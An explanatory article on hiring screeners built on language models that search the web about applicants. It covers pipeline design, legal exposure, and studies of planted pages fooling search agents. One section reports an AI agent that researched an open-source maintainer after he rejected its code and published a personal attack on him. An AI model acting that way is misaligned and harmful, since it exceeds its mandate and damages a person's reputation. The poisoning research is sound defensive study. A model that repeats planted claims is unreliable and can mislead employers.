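# Hiring screeners built on language models that read the open web about applicants

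## How hiring models come to read the open web about applicants

Employers have looked applicants up online for many years, mostly by typing a name into a search engine. Some now use language models for this. These are programs, trained on very large amounts of text, that can read documents and write about them. A web-reading screener is a hiring tool in which a language model uses online material about an applicant that the applicant did not submit. The material may come from a live web search or from a profile that a company compiled earlier. The tool gives a summary, a warning flag or a score to the people who decide on interviews.

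Most screening by language model does not use the open web. *When Hiring Becomes Agent-Mediated* (2026) describes the usual arrangement as one call to a model over two fixed texts, a résumé and a job description. The applicant and the employer therefore wrote everything the model reads. A tool that searches the web also reads text written by strangers, and neither the applicant nor the employer may know who they are.

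Denise Harrowell, an invented applicant, is 52 and has run payroll for mid-sized firms for twenty years. She applies to an American company for a job as payroll manager. Her church's website lists her as its treasurer, with a photograph. On a free blogging site, an anonymous author has published a page claiming that she stole from a former employer, which then hushed the matter up. The story is false, and Harrowell does not know that the page exists. It is a planted page, meaning one published so that search tools or models will repeat its claims.

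### One application, step by step

Employers rarely publish how their screeners work, but *AI-Driven Decision-Making System for Hiring Process* (Filatova, Zelenchuk and Filatov, 2025) describes one in detail and reports a test on 64 real applicants for a mid-level programming job. The system runs mostly on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024. Harrowell's application could take the same route, except for the coding test, which payroll managers do not sit.

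The process begins when Harrowell sends a résumé and answers a few set questions, which software converts to plain text. For résumés, it uses optical character recognition, which reads the page as a picture, partly for security. An applicant can hide an embedded instruction in a résumé, which is text addressed to the model and meant to direct its output, for example in white letters on a white background. Letters that don't show in the picture never reach the model. A model then fills in a fixed template with her education, jobs and skills. Some recruitment systems also let a model complete a thin résumé, which risks turning plausible guesses into false biographical evidence, according to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of the field. In those systems, material that Harrowell never supplied can enter her file before any search begins.

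A search agent then looks for her on LinkedIn, GitHub, Instagram, X, Telegram and other services, and searches more widely through DuckDuckGo. The agent is a language model that issues web searches, reads the results and writes an answer from them. Most of the outside text enters at this step. If the employer buys a compiled profile, the text entered earlier, when the vendor collected it. The picture-reading trick protects the model from the résumé, but Filatova and colleagues describe no comparable filter for web pages.

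The agent also has to check that it has found the right Denise Harrowell. In this system it compares the jobs and skills on each account with the résumé, and if it is still very unsure and the résumé gives no links, it writes to ask the applicant. Commercial tools can match faces as well. The staffing firm 4 Corner Resources, summarising reporting by the *Wall Street Journal* in July 2026, says the screening company Ferretly links the profile photo on an anonymous account to pictures elsewhere online, and reports the match to the employer once it is at least 70% confident. If the confidence scores are accurate, up to three in ten matches at the threshold belong to somebody else. In Bloomberg Government's *AI Hiring Tools Violate Federal Law. What Employers Must Know* (2026), Daniel Cohen, a consumer lawyer, lists the "mixed file", in which one person's record ends up under another's name,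 among the common errors of automated checks.

Careful matching does not protect Harrowell, though. The planted page makes a false claim about her, but it gives her full name and former employer, so it matches her résumé.

The agent notes where its findings agree or conflict with the résumé, and extracts "red flags" such as signs of deception, calls to terrorism or toxic language. A later module looks for further negative signs, including long employment gaps and a lack of public evidence for the applicant's claims. An applicant can therefore also lose points when a search finds nothing. 4 Corner Resources mentions another company, RefAssured, that is building software to flag people with suspiciously little online presence, so staying off the internet would not have been safe for Harrowell either.

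The evaluator model, the language model that summarises, scores or ranks applicants, then turns all this into three numbers between 0 and 1: technical fit, culture fit and risk. The formula is

score = β × technical fit + (1 − β) × culture fit − risk

where β is a weight between 0 and 1 that the employer chooses. Suppose β is 0.6 and Harrowell gets 0.9 for technical fit and 0.7 for culture fit. That makes 0.82 before risk. With a trivial risk penalty of 0.05 she ends on 0.77. If the planted page pushes the penalty to 0.45, she ends on 0.37. (The inputs are made up; the arithmetic is the system's.) The two kinds of fit share a single weight between them, while risk comes off in full, so a large enough penalty can sink a perfect candidate. Filatova and colleagues say that they use public data primarily to verify key claims and not to drive the main score. The formula leaves plenty of room for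 it to do both.

The system ranks all 64 applicants and forwards the top ten to a recruiter, who reads a report on each that includes the reasons for any deductions. The recruiter can check the claims or ask for the next batch, and makes the final decision. Unless the recruiter asks for more, no person looks at the other 54 applicants at this stage, and Harrowell, with a score of 0.37, is probably one of them. If she does make the top ten, the recruiter sees a line about an allegation of theft. The recruiter would have to open the source to see the anonymous author and the free blogging address, which might have made a person suspicious.

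Scores like these are also less reliable than they look. When the campaign group Privacy International tested two recruitment platforms for *Humanless Resources?*, published in July 2026, the same algorithm gave identical CVs different scores on different attempts, with little or no explanation of how it had reached them. Users saw the scores and other algorithmic assessments by default.

In Filatova and colleagues' own test, an experienced recruiter picked 21 of the 64 applicants for a technical interview. The system picked 16 of those 21, plus two whom the recruiter had turned down. A junior recruiter picked 14, plus three whom the experienced recruiter had turned down. The researchers estimate that the system needed 1.70 hours per qualified candidate, against 3.33 for the experienced recruiter, and that screening cost $2.29 against $50. These results are good, but they cover one job and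 rely on one recruiter's judgement. The test also scored the pipeline as a whole, so it doesn't show how often the search step picked the wrong account or took in something untrue, which is what Harrowell would need to know.

### Four set-ups

The same search can happen under quite different commercial arrangements. It matters a good deal legally who runs the search and who keeps the file.

In a recruiter's chatbot search, the recruiter types Harrowell's name into a general-purpose chatbot and reads the answer, with no hiring vendor involved. A guide to ChatGPT for recruiters from the course provider Coursera explains that the chatbot can search the web in real time, and warns that it can also present inaccurate answers as fact. The search is easy to do, but there seems to be no survey of how many recruiters run applicants' names through a chatbot, and no documented case of one doing so.

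An employer-built screener is a pipeline that an employer assembles for its own applicants from a rented model and search tools. One example is the system of Filatova and colleagues, designed with a small, technically minded company in mind. OpenAI supplies the model, but the employer chooses the sources, sets the weights and holds the file.

Some outside vendors combine data about applicants into a profile and return a score. Eightfold, whose customers include Microsoft and PayPal, sells such a product, but what data it uses is in dispute. *These Job Seekers Say AI Unfairly Blocked Them From Work* (Rumage, 2026) reports that Eightfold has advertised a data set covering more than a billion workers, including data from career sites, job boards and LinkedIn. Applicants who sued the company in January 2026, in *Kistler v. Eightfold*, allege that it also collects social media profiles, location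 data and device activity, and scores people from 0 to 5. Eightfold told HR Brew (*AI-powered hiring platform Eightfold AI faces lawsuit over hiring data*) that it does not scrape social media or personal web history, and that its platform uses data from candidates and customers. A page like the one about Harrowell might lower her score without anyone at the employer learning why if the allegation is right, but if Eightfold's denial is right, the page should never enter the platform unless a customer adds it.

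The last set-up is a background-check report, which an employer orders on a named applicant from a screening firm such as Fama. According to Fama's *Choose Your Report*, the employer enters the candidate's details, an "AI-powered search" covers more than 10,000 online sources, and the report arrives within 48 business hours of the candidate's consent. The company's listing in SHRM's *Employment Screening and Verification* directory adds that a filter blocks out protected traits and irrelevant material and highlights only misconduct as the employer defines it. If Fama's descriptions of its own product are accurate, the filter would remove Harrowell's church from the report and keep the theft.

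Fama says its patented pipeline classifies content with machine-learning algorithms, a broader category than language models, and the company also advertises trained human analysts. Recruiting Headlines' *Fama Technologies 2025 Report* (2026) puts the share of screenings that surfaced a misconduct risk at 6.45%, or about one in 15, but this figure doesn't measure how many of the flags were correct. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, lists Fama in its public directory of consumer reporting companies, and the entry, CFPB's *Fama Technologies*, explains how people can request their file and dispute errors in it.

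### How many employers do this

Survey estimates of AI use in hiring vary widely. The most useful survey is probably one from December 2025 by SHRM, the American association of human-resources professionals, which polled 1,908 people in the field. It found that 39% of organisations used AI in HR, rising to 60% among the largest, and that 27% used it in recruiting. iprospectcheck's *The 2026 State of Screening Report* (2026), based on a survey of 1,500 managers and company owners, gives similar figures, with 31.6% using AI somewhere in hiring and 15.8% using it to review résumés. Resume Genius, which sells résumé-writing software, reported 87% and 58% for the same two questions in June 2026. It polled hiring managers and members of hiring teams through an online panel, and its write-up gives the sample as 1,500 in one place and 1,000 in another. The lower figures are more credible, but even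 they cover uses ranging from scheduling interviews to ranking people.

The commonly cited share of employers who look applicants up online is 70%. The law firm Fisher Phillips repeats it as current in *Employers Turn to AI to Screen Candidates' Social Media*. It comes from a survey reported in CareerBuilder's *7 in 10 Employers Research Job Candidates Online*, and Ferretly's *The most-quoted statistic about online conduct and hiring is nine years old* dates the fieldwork to early 2017. A repeat in 2018 again found 70%, and Security Magazine's *70 Percent Of Employers Check Candidates' Social Media Profiles* (2018) reported that 57% of the employers who looked had found something that led them not to hire a candidate. The 2026 figures from iprospectcheck are much lower. They show that 22.3% of companies check social media through a formal provider, 12.1% do it informally through HR, and 37.6%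 do not do it at all. Both iprospectcheck and Ferretly sell screening. Managers may also be unaware of their colleagues' searches or choose not to report them.

No good figure exists for how many employers use language models to look up applicants online. The closest comes from an August 2025 survey by the résumé site Resume.org, reported in HR Tech Feed's *1 in 3 Companies Anticipate AI Running Their Entire Hiring Process by 2026*. Of the 57% of companies that used AI in hiring, 63% used it for "researching applicants", or about 36% of all companies. It is unclear from the published summary whether that research included the web or only the application. In the same survey, only 26% required human oversight of every rejection. Resume Genius found that 35% of hiring managers used AI for "background checks and verification", and iprospectcheck found that 7.9% used it for background screening.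 These figures support only a broad estimate, from a few percent to a third.

Lower prices may spread deep vetting of applicants faster than surveys can track. Ferretly's chief executive told the *Wall Street Journal* that his firm used to reserve such vetting for senior roles, and that some clients now order it for every customer-facing hire.

### What the two bodies of law are for

Consumer-reporting law covers files that companies compile about people and sell to others who make decisions about them. In the United States, the main statute is the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 (FCRA), which gives people ways to see and correct these files. According to the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2024-06* (2024), which the bureau withdrew in 2025, the senators behind the act worried that an incomplete report could damage someone's career.

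Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a consumer reporting agency is a business that regularly assembles or evaluates information on people to furnish consumer reports to others. A consumer report is a communication by such an agency about a person's character, reputation or similar traits that is used, or expected to be used, for purposes such as hiring. The agency must follow "reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy". The Federal Trade Commission explains this phrase to screening firms in *When is an employment background screening company a "consumer reporting agency"?*. An employer that takes adverse action, meaning a decision against the applicant such as a rejection, must notify the applicant if it based the decision on a consumer report. Only 40.4% of the companies in iprospectcheck's survey had a documented process for this.

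Anti-discrimination law limits the reasons for which an employer may reject an applicant, whatever technology it uses. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers race, religion and sex, among other traits, and a separate statute protects workers aged 40 and over. Disparate treatment means treating an applicant worse because of such a trait. Disparate impact means using a neutral practice that disproportionately screens out a protected group and that the needs of the job do not justify. Online searches raise the problem of disparate treatment almost automatically, since a profile can reveal an applicant's religion or sexual orientation before anyone has met them. CareerBuilder's *Majority of small businesses use social media to screen job candidates* describes a common precaution, in which someone other than the decision-maker does the search and passes on a short report without those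 details. In a web-reading screener, the same model may both find Harrowell's church and score her for culture fit.

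## The article an AI agent published about Scott Shambaugh

Harrowell's planted page is invented, but a similar article about a real person, Scott Shambaugh, appeared in February 2026. Its author was apparently an AI agent, a program in which a language model plans and carries out tasks with little supervision. Shambaugh's series of four blog posts, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, gives the fullest account.

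Scott Shambaugh is an engineer who helps maintain matplotlib, a free library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. It has about 130 million downloads a month, according to his first post, which Longterm Wiki's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* preserves in part. Volunteers like him review code changes that outsiders propose through GitHub, a site where programmers share and discuss code. Poor AI-generated submissions had been taking up so much of their time that the project now required a human who could show that they understood any new code.

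### From a rejected change to a public accusation

On 10 February an account under the name MJ Rathbun proposed a small change to matplotlib's code, replacing a few calls to a function from NumPy, a separate library for numerical work, with a faster equivalent. An AI agent ran the account using OpenClaw, free software that lets a language model operate a computer and act online. Willison (2026), in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, noted that the change answered an issue labelled "Good first issue". Shambaugh had found the possible speed-up himself, and he spent longer describing and measuring it than the fix would have taken him so that a new programmer could learn by making the change. He therefore closed the agent's request. The maintainers later decided that the gain was too fragile to justify the change, whoever submitted it.

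The agent then looked Shambaugh up. Its log, *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), published on the agent's own website, includes the commands it ran under the comment "Research the target". These fetched his GitHub profile and listed his earlier contributions. Shambaugh says that the agent also searched the wider internet for personal information. The agent wrote an article of about 1,100 words, "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story", published it on GitHub's free web-hosting service, and posted a link under the closed request. The log lists "Research is weaponizable" as a lesson and includes a plan to watch whether Shambaugh "responds or doubles down".

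An apology appeared on the agent's site on 11 February, the same date as the article. In the post, *Matplotlib Truce and Lessons Learned*, which Longterm Wiki copied, the agent conceded that its response had been "personal and unfair" and that the issue was for new human contributors. Accounts differ on what happened to the original article. The Register's *AI bot seemingly shames developer for rejected pull request* (2026) reported that it was no longer on the site, though a copy remained in the code history. Shambaugh later wrote that it had not been taken down after the apology.

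The operator came forward anonymously about six days after the article appeared. In a statement that Shambaugh published, the operator said they had set up the agent as a "social experiment" to find and fix bugs in scientific software, and had told it to blog often about its work. They supervised it only through messages of five to ten words. When the agent reported a comment from another programmer, the operator usually answered "you respond, dont ask me". After the complaints about the article, the operator told it to "act more professional" and left it running.

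### Evidence on whether the agent acted alone

Shambaugh gives 75% odds that the agent wrote and published the article without its operator's direction or approval. He gives 20% odds that the operator ordered or approved it, and 5% that a human was posing as an AI.

Shambaugh's best-known evidence is a record of the account's GitHub activity, which he compiled using a method from a reader, Robert Lehmann. The account was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, and the article appeared eight hours in. No person keeps such a schedule, and the long posts followed one another too quickly for someone to have researched and typed them by hand. The agent's posts also have the typical features of AI prose, while the operator's statement has spelling mistakes and a different kind of apostrophe.

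This is strong evidence against a human posing as an AI, but much weaker evidence about whether the operator gave an order, because an agent that works around the clock can still take an instruction in the eighth hour. Rathbun's log shows that everything from the code submission to the public quarrel happened within two of the 59 hours, so someone could have steered that part. Deciding between the 75% and 20% explanations therefore depends mostly on the operator's word and the file that defined the agent's personality.

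OpenClaw calls this file the agent's "soul" document, and the agent can edit it. The version the operator released calls the agent a "scientific programming God" and includes the instructions "Don't stand down", "Call things out" and "Don't be an asshole". It has no instruction to attack anybody, but a model following it could plausibly answer a rejection with a tirade. Shambaugh thinks the operator wrote some of the lines and the agent added others over time. The operator claims not to know when "Don't stand down" was added.

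There are good reasons to doubt this story. Nobody has verified the operator's identity, and the file could be a fabrication. The public record covers only what the agent did on GitHub, and the operator could have sent it messages at any point during the 59 hours. The published denial is also unclear. It includes the words "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", but the sentences before and after begin "I did not", which suggests that a "not" is missing. According to Techdirt's *Ars Technica Retracts Story Featuring Fake Quotes Made Up By AI*, the operator probably prompted the campaign.

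Shambaugh's ranking still seems reasonable. The agent apologised within a day or so and attacked nobody else, which doesn't fit a troll very well, and the article had little obvious chance of going viral. But the 75% is his own estimate, and although he is well informed, he is also the article's target. Who, if anyone, asked for the article matters a lot to a defamation claim, but not to a screener that reads the web, since the page is the same either way.

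### What in the article was true

American defamation law broadly requires that someone communicated a false statement of fact to a person other than its subject, and was at least careless about whether it was true. Truth is a defence, and opinion is usually safe unless it implies a false fact that a court could test, as the US Supreme Court explained in *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal* (1990). True statements, opinions and false statements of fact on an accusatory page can all harm its subject, but only the false statements of fact give the subject much to sue over.

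Much of the agent's case against Shambaugh was true. He closed the request because the contributor was an AI agent, and he had made performance improvements himself, at least seven by the agent's count. The agent complains in the log that matplotlib accepted his 25% speed-up but rejected the agent's 36% one. The 36% is a real measurement, but in Longterm Wiki's copy of *PR #31132* the agent credits it to the original issue, which Shambaugh had written and benchmarked. The issue also reported 24% in another situation, a figure that would have made the agent's improvement look slightly smaller than his.

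Shambaugh says the article presented "hallucinated details as truth", meaning details the model made up, but his follow-up posts do not list them. He also says it ignored context, and that distortion is easier to see. In its log, the agent described a decision "purely based on contributor identity" and left out why the project had kept this issue for newcomers. A reader who knows only that Shambaugh rejected a contributor for being an AI, while doing the same sort of work himself, will probably think badly of him. Courts in many states allow claims over true statements that create a false impression, but such claims are difficult to win.

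The most hurtful parts of the article were opinion. According to Shambaugh, it speculated that he felt threatened and insecure and was protecting his "fiefdom", and it called his decision discrimination. A court would probably treat most of this as abuse or as opinion about known events, but a screener might not separate opinion from fact. Filatova and colleagues' system extracts "red flags" from what it finds, and a brief entry reading "accused of discrimination" would be accurate but very misleading. Harrowell would have a stronger legal claim than Shambaugh, because her page falsely states as fact that she stole from a named employer.

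### How far it reached

WTOP's *Are you ready for AI to defame you online* (2026) quotes Shambaugh as saying that the agent's article was on the first page of Google results for his name a day after the incident. This was one person's search, and results vary between users and over time, but a recruiter or search agent looking him up that week could easily have found it.

Shambaugh also estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side. This is his impression rather than a survey result, and people who comment on such a story are not typical of employers. Support for the agent generally appeared where somebody had linked directly to its site, and not where people had read his account or the full GitHub discussion. A search agent that opens only the accusing page has the same one-sided information as readers who followed those links. Experiments are needed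 to find out how often models repeat what such pages say.

Shambaugh asked WTOP's audience to imagine that the HR department at his next job sends his application to ChatGPT and asks it to check him out, and that the chatbot finds the article. In his first post, he had also wondered whether a model might side with a fellow AI. Both worries are predictions, and his follow-up posts don't mention any employer who read the article or any job he lost because of it.

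Shambaugh had unusual advantages as a victim. He understood at once that the author was a program, and he had time that same day to start writing a reply, which he hoped would drown out the accusation. An applicant like Harrowell can't reply, because she doesn't know that the page about her exists.

When Shambaugh asked chatbots to research his own case, their safety filters often ended the conversation. Readers of his blog suggested this was because people had filled the agent's GitHub pages with embedded instructions and a string of text that makes Anthropic's Claude models refuse to continue. If they were right, strangers angry at the agent had made Shambaugh harder to look up, and a screener that counts missing evidence against an applicant could penalise him for that too.

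The case may be rare. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* collects six reports of it, and the only similar incident its editors link is a sequel to the same story. But the database relies on people to submit reports, and most targets of such an article would be less able than Shambaugh to recognise that an AI agent had written it.

### The quotations he never gave

On Friday 13 February, the technology news site Ars Technica published an article about the incident. It attributed several sentences to Shambaugh's blog that he had not written, including a warning that inaccurate content "can become part of a persistent public record".

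Shambaugh guessed that a reporter had asked ChatGPT or a similar tool for quotations, and that the model had made up plausible ones because it couldn't open his blog, which blocks AI agents. Benj Edwards, the senior AI reporter responsible, gave a somewhat different explanation. Briefly's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes* quotes him as saying that he was working from bed with a fever and had been using an experimental tool based on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to extract passages word for word. The OECD's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI-Generated Fabricated Quotes Published* (2026) also names ChatGPT. The accounts agree that AI produced the words and that nobody checked them against the source, but they don't establish whether the block on the blog caused the failure.

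Ars Technica withdrew the story. In the site's *Editor's Note* (2026), dated 15 February, editor-in-chief Ken Fisher admitted that the story had attributed AI-generated quotations to someone "who did not say them". The company later dismissed Edwards, as Futurism's *Drawing Lines* reported. Shambaugh called this an example of accountability working, since readers knew whom to blame and the publication had a reputation to lose. His one complaint was that an earlier notice said only that the story "did not meet our standards", which some people took to mean that the attack on him had never happened.

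Harrowell's trouble starts with a false page, but in the Ars Technica case the source was accurate and the reporter, who meant no harm, published invented quotations. A screener could introduce errors the same way. If its search agent cannot open an applicant's website and fills the gap with plausible text, the recruiter gets a false statement that appears nowhere on the web, so the applicant has no page to take down. A filter that trusted established news sites over free blogs would have guarded well against the AI agent's article about Shambaugh but poorly against the invented quotations, because Ars Technica is a respected publication.

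### What defamation law offers

The obvious person for Shambaugh to sue is the agent's operator, whose name he does not know. He could sue an unnamed defendant and ask the court to order GitHub to hand over any identifying information it has. GitHub should have some, since it told The Register that it allows automated accounts with a valid email address, so long as the account holder takes responsibility for what they do. But courts usually want evidence of a viable claim before they unmask an anonymous speaker, and an email address may not identify anyone. Techdirt places Shambaugh in the Denver area, and Colorado gives defamation plaintiffs one year to sue, so if its law applies he has until about February 2027. In his follow-up posts, Shambaugh says he asked the operator to shut the agent down and GitHub to preserve the account, but he doesn't mention a lawsuit.

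If Shambaugh found the operator, he would have to prove fault, which is difficult when it is unclear how far the agent acted on its own. An operator who ordered the article knowing that parts of it were false would be in much the same position as any other libeller. One who never read it could argue that he cannot have lied in a text he had not seen. Where carelessness is enough to establish fault, Shambaugh could answer that it was careless to give a combative agent a public website and tell it not to ask before responding. But on matters of public concern, Colorado courts require even private individuals to show that the defendant knew of the falsehood or recklessly disregarded the truth. Recklessness generally means having had real doubts, and an operator who paid no attention may have had none. The rule developed around newspapers, whose editors read what they print, and here it would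 benefit operators who don't read what their agents publish.

In practice, Shambaugh could not hold GitHub liable for the article, which it only hosted. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. The same rule would protect the blogging site that carries Harrowell's page, even after she complained about it, although the site could choose to remove the page.

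It is unsettled whether Section 230 protects a company from liability for text that its own model generates, since no other person wrote it. In Shambaugh's case, nobody has even publicly established which model generated the article. The operator switched between models from several providers, so that no one company could see everything the agent was doing.

Suits against AI companies over what their chatbots say have mostly gone badly for the people suing. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a journalist asked ChatGPT about a real lawsuit, and it replied that Mark Walters, a radio host who had nothing to do with the case, was accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, finding that the journalist had seen warnings about errors and had not believed the claim, that Walters had not shown OpenAI was at fault, and that he had suffered no damage.

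Jeffery Battle, an aerospace educator, sued Microsoft because its Bing search had combined his biography with that of Jeffrey Battle, a convicted terrorist. This error is closer to the "mixed file" of background checks. In 2024 a federal court in Maryland sent the suit to private arbitration because the educator had accepted Microsoft's terms of use.

*Wolf River Electric v. Google* may turn out differently. Wolf River, a solar installer in Minnesota, sued in 2025 after Google's AI-written search summaries falsely stated that the state's attorney general was suing the company. It says customers cancelled contracts because of what they had read. The case was still pending in late 2025. Unlike Walters, the company can point to readers who believed the statement and acted on it. A rejected applicant would be in a similar position if she could prove why the employer rejected her.

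Defamation law would treat Harrowell differently under the four set-ups:

| Set-up | Possible claim over the screener's output | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiter's chatbot search | Against the chatbot's maker, for telling the recruiter that she stole | Warnings about errors, and proof of fault, as in *Walters* |
| Employer-built screener | Against the employer | Many states do not count statements inside one company as publication, or give them a qualified privilege |
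| Vendor's profile and score | Against the vendor, for what it told the employer | A bare number may not state any fact about her |
| Background-check report | Against the screening firm | The FCRA bars many such claims unless the firm acted with malice or meant to injure her |

The fourth row reflects a bargain in the FCRA, which gives people access to their files and in return limits defamation suits based on what they learn from that access. In the other three set-ups, if the FCRA doesn't apply, Harrowell keeps her full right to sue for defamation. But defamation law gives her no right to see what the screener wrote about her, so she may never find out she has a claim.

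## Experiments with planted web pages and embedded instructions

In February 2026 Thomas Germain, a technology reporter at the BBC, spent 20 minutes writing a false article about himself and put it on his personal website. The article ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs, placed him first, and cited a championship in South Dakota that does not exist. Within 24 hours ChatGPT, Google's Gemini app and the AI Overviews at the top of Google's search results were repeating the ranking to people who asked about it. Germain reported that Claude did not repeat it. *Poisoning AI Training Data* (Schneier on Security, 2026) quotes his account.

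Despite that title, the chatbots had almost certainly not learned the claim in training, which takes far longer than a day. They searched the web when asked, found Germain's page and wrote an answer from it, just as a chatbot does when a recruiter uses it to search for an applicant.

One page by an author with no special skills was therefore enough, at least once. A few answers from a few chatbots can't show how often it would be enough, and Germain's topic was about the easiest possible. No other page discussed it, the natural question closely matched his title, and the claim was harmless. A recruiter who types Harrowell's name is asking a much broader question, and the false page that comes back accuses Harrowell of a crime. A model might handle that accusation more carefully than a joke about hot dogs, but Germain's test can't show whether it would.

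Katie Notopoulos, a reporter at Business Insider, then published a rival page that put herself first, and it failed. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain suggests that a BBC article and several blog posts had helped his own page by mentioning his victory, even though the BBC article called it false. If he is right, publicly denying an accusation may make it easier to find. Coverage can also correct the record, though no outlet is going to report on the page about Harrowell. A reader of Schneier's blog posted an answer from Grok, another chatbot, that described Germain's article as a deliberate fake and listed outlets that had reported the stunt.

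### What the companies have changed

Google and OpenAI told Germain that they already knew about the problem and were working on it. Google has since edited the opening of its spam policy. The old version covered techniques for deceiving users or pushing content up the rankings, and the new one adds "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search", according to Search Engine Land's comparison. PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026) notes that the edit, made on 15 May 2026, introduced no new rules. Google told reporters much the same, according to Ticong's *Google's AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages* (2026).

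Google can rank a site that breaks the policy lower in search results or remove it altogether. But most of the practices it lists are tricks for gaining prominence, such as buying links, mass-producing pages or hiding text from human readers. The ban on hidden text would cover some embedded instructions on web pages. An anonymous author who writes one plain lie about Harrowell on a free blog has used none of these tricks. Google could still decide that the page deceives users, but only if its automated systems recognised the lie or somebody reported it, and Harrowell doesn't know the page exists.

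There is some evidence of improvement. *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds* (Rijo, 2026) describes measurements by Ray, the search consultant whose tip prompted Germain's experiment. Ray ran 100 queries about business software and looked at Google AI answers that cited a company's own "best of" list with that company at the top. Of these answers, 83% did not recommend the company, so Google's system can apparently cite a page without accepting its main claim. However, Ray earns part of her living from companies that Google has penalised, and a firm praising itself is much easier to spot than a stranger accusing someone else. *John Mueller Says Eventually Systems Will Catch The AI Spam* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that later in October, Google's John Mueller still said success against such tactics would come "eventually".

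A larger test on the live web, also published in October 2026, suggests that web-searching models still often repeat planted content without warning. For *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) chose 56 topics with little reliable material, published one page on each, and put questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro. The planted content, or a link to it, appeared in 31% of answers. In total, 29.6% of answers used the content itself, and about a quarter of those included a warning, so roughly 22% of all answers passed on planted material without one.

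Guerra and colleagues also varied the tone of the questions. Sceptical questions led to slightly fewer successes and slightly more warnings than excited or neutral ones, but the researchers could rule out an effect large enough to halve the odds of success. Recruiters probably gain little by phrasing their questions sceptically.

### How search agents handle a page they have read

Germain and Guerra's team depended on whatever the search engines returned. In June 2026, Chen, Ren and colleagues removed that uncertainty in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* to measure whether a model endorses a false page after reading it.

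The search agents in the study work in a loop. An agent receives a question, and at each step it either runs searches or stops and writes a recommendation based on everything it has read. A search returns a ranked list of results, each with an address, a title, a short snippet and, where software could extract it, the text of the page. The agent adds these results to what it has already gathered before the next step.

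Chen and colleagues placed their own program between the agent and Google. The program answered each search with ten real results saved earlier, after replacing one or three of them with planted pages. The researchers put nothing false on the real web. They assumed an attacker who could publish pages disguised as research, news or forum discussion, but could not alter Google's rankings, take over government sites or Wikipedia, or see the agent's instructions.

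The adversary did have one very large advantage. The researchers assumed that any relevant search would return at least one planted page, and they forced the agent's first search to be a query that did. Every rate in the study is therefore the chance that a model endorses a false claim once a search has returned the planted page. The study did not measure how often a real search engine would return one.

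The questions asked for products and services in health, finance, law and consumer technology, with 11 questions in each field. For every question, the adversary wanted the agent to recommend an invented brand. A second model, GPT-5.4-mini, judged whether the agent had done so, and counted recommendations even if they came with a disclaimer such as advice to consult a professional. GPT-5.4-mini was also one of the 13 models tested, so it judged its own answers too, but Claude Opus 4.7 reached the same verdict on every case in a sample that it judged again. Without planted pages, none of the 572 answers endorsed an invented brand. GPT-5.4-mini had judged that one did, but a person corrected that verdict.

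Each model was tested on 264 attacked cases under six conditions. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the model endorsed the false claim, first across all six conditions and then in the three that worked best.

| Model | All attacks | One page posing as an authority | Three pages that seem to agree independently | Three pages that cite one another |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.4 | 27.3 | 72.7 | 65.9 |
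| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 25.8 | 25.0 | 45.5 | 75.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.2 | 18.2 | 52.3 | 50.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 20.1 | 22.7 | 34.1 | 61.4 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 17.4 | 25.0 | 29.5 | 45.5 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 14.4 | 13.6 | 29.5 | 40.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.5 | 18.2 | 27.3 | 29.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.1 | 11.4 | 9.1 | 31.8 |
| Grok 4.3 | 7.6 | 6.8 | 9.1 | 29.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 7.2 | 9.1 | 2.3 | 29.5 |
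| GPT-5.4-nano | 6.4 | 6.8 | 9.1 | 22.7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.8 | 0.0 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Average | 13.4 | 14.2 | 24.8 | 37.2 |

The choice of model mattered more than any other factor. Claude Sonnet 4.6 endorsed no false claims, while Gemini 3 Flash endorsed one in 83 of its 264 cases. Cheaper models often did worse than more expensive ones from the same company, as Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash did. An employer who screens thousands of people has a financial reason to choose the cheaper model, and applicants have no way of knowing which one it chose.

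In a further test on Gemini 3 Flash, extra pages helped the adversary only if they seemed independent of one another. The endorsement rate then rose from 39% with one planted page to 55% with two and 77% with three. Copies of the same page made almost no difference, and neither did a page's position in the list of results.

A model's answer could also shift without endorsing anything. Chen and colleagues scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how far it had moved from the correct answer towards the adversary's goal. When three pages cited one another and the model still declined to endorse the brand, 15% of answers had moved by at least 0.3 compared with the same model's answer on clean results. Even Claude Sonnet 4.6 moved that far in eight of its 264 cases. In a hiring tool that gives applicants a numerical risk score, such a shift could worsen an applicant's score without leaving the recruiter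 any claim to check.

### Retrieval times endorsement

A planted page harms an applicant only if two things happen. The search has to return the page, and the model has to accept what it finds there. The chance of both is

P(claim gets through) = P(search returns the page) × P(model endorses it, once it has read it)

Suppose Harrowell applies for 20 jobs with employers who use web-reading screeners. Few pages mention her, so assume the search returns the planted page 80% of the time. The second factor is the average rate for one page posing as an authority, 14.2%. Multiplying 0.8 by 0.142 gives about 0.11, so the accusation would get through in roughly two of her 20 applications. That number would rise to more than four if all the employers used Gemini 3 Flash, which has a rate of 27.3%, and fall to zero if they all used Claude Sonnet 4.6.

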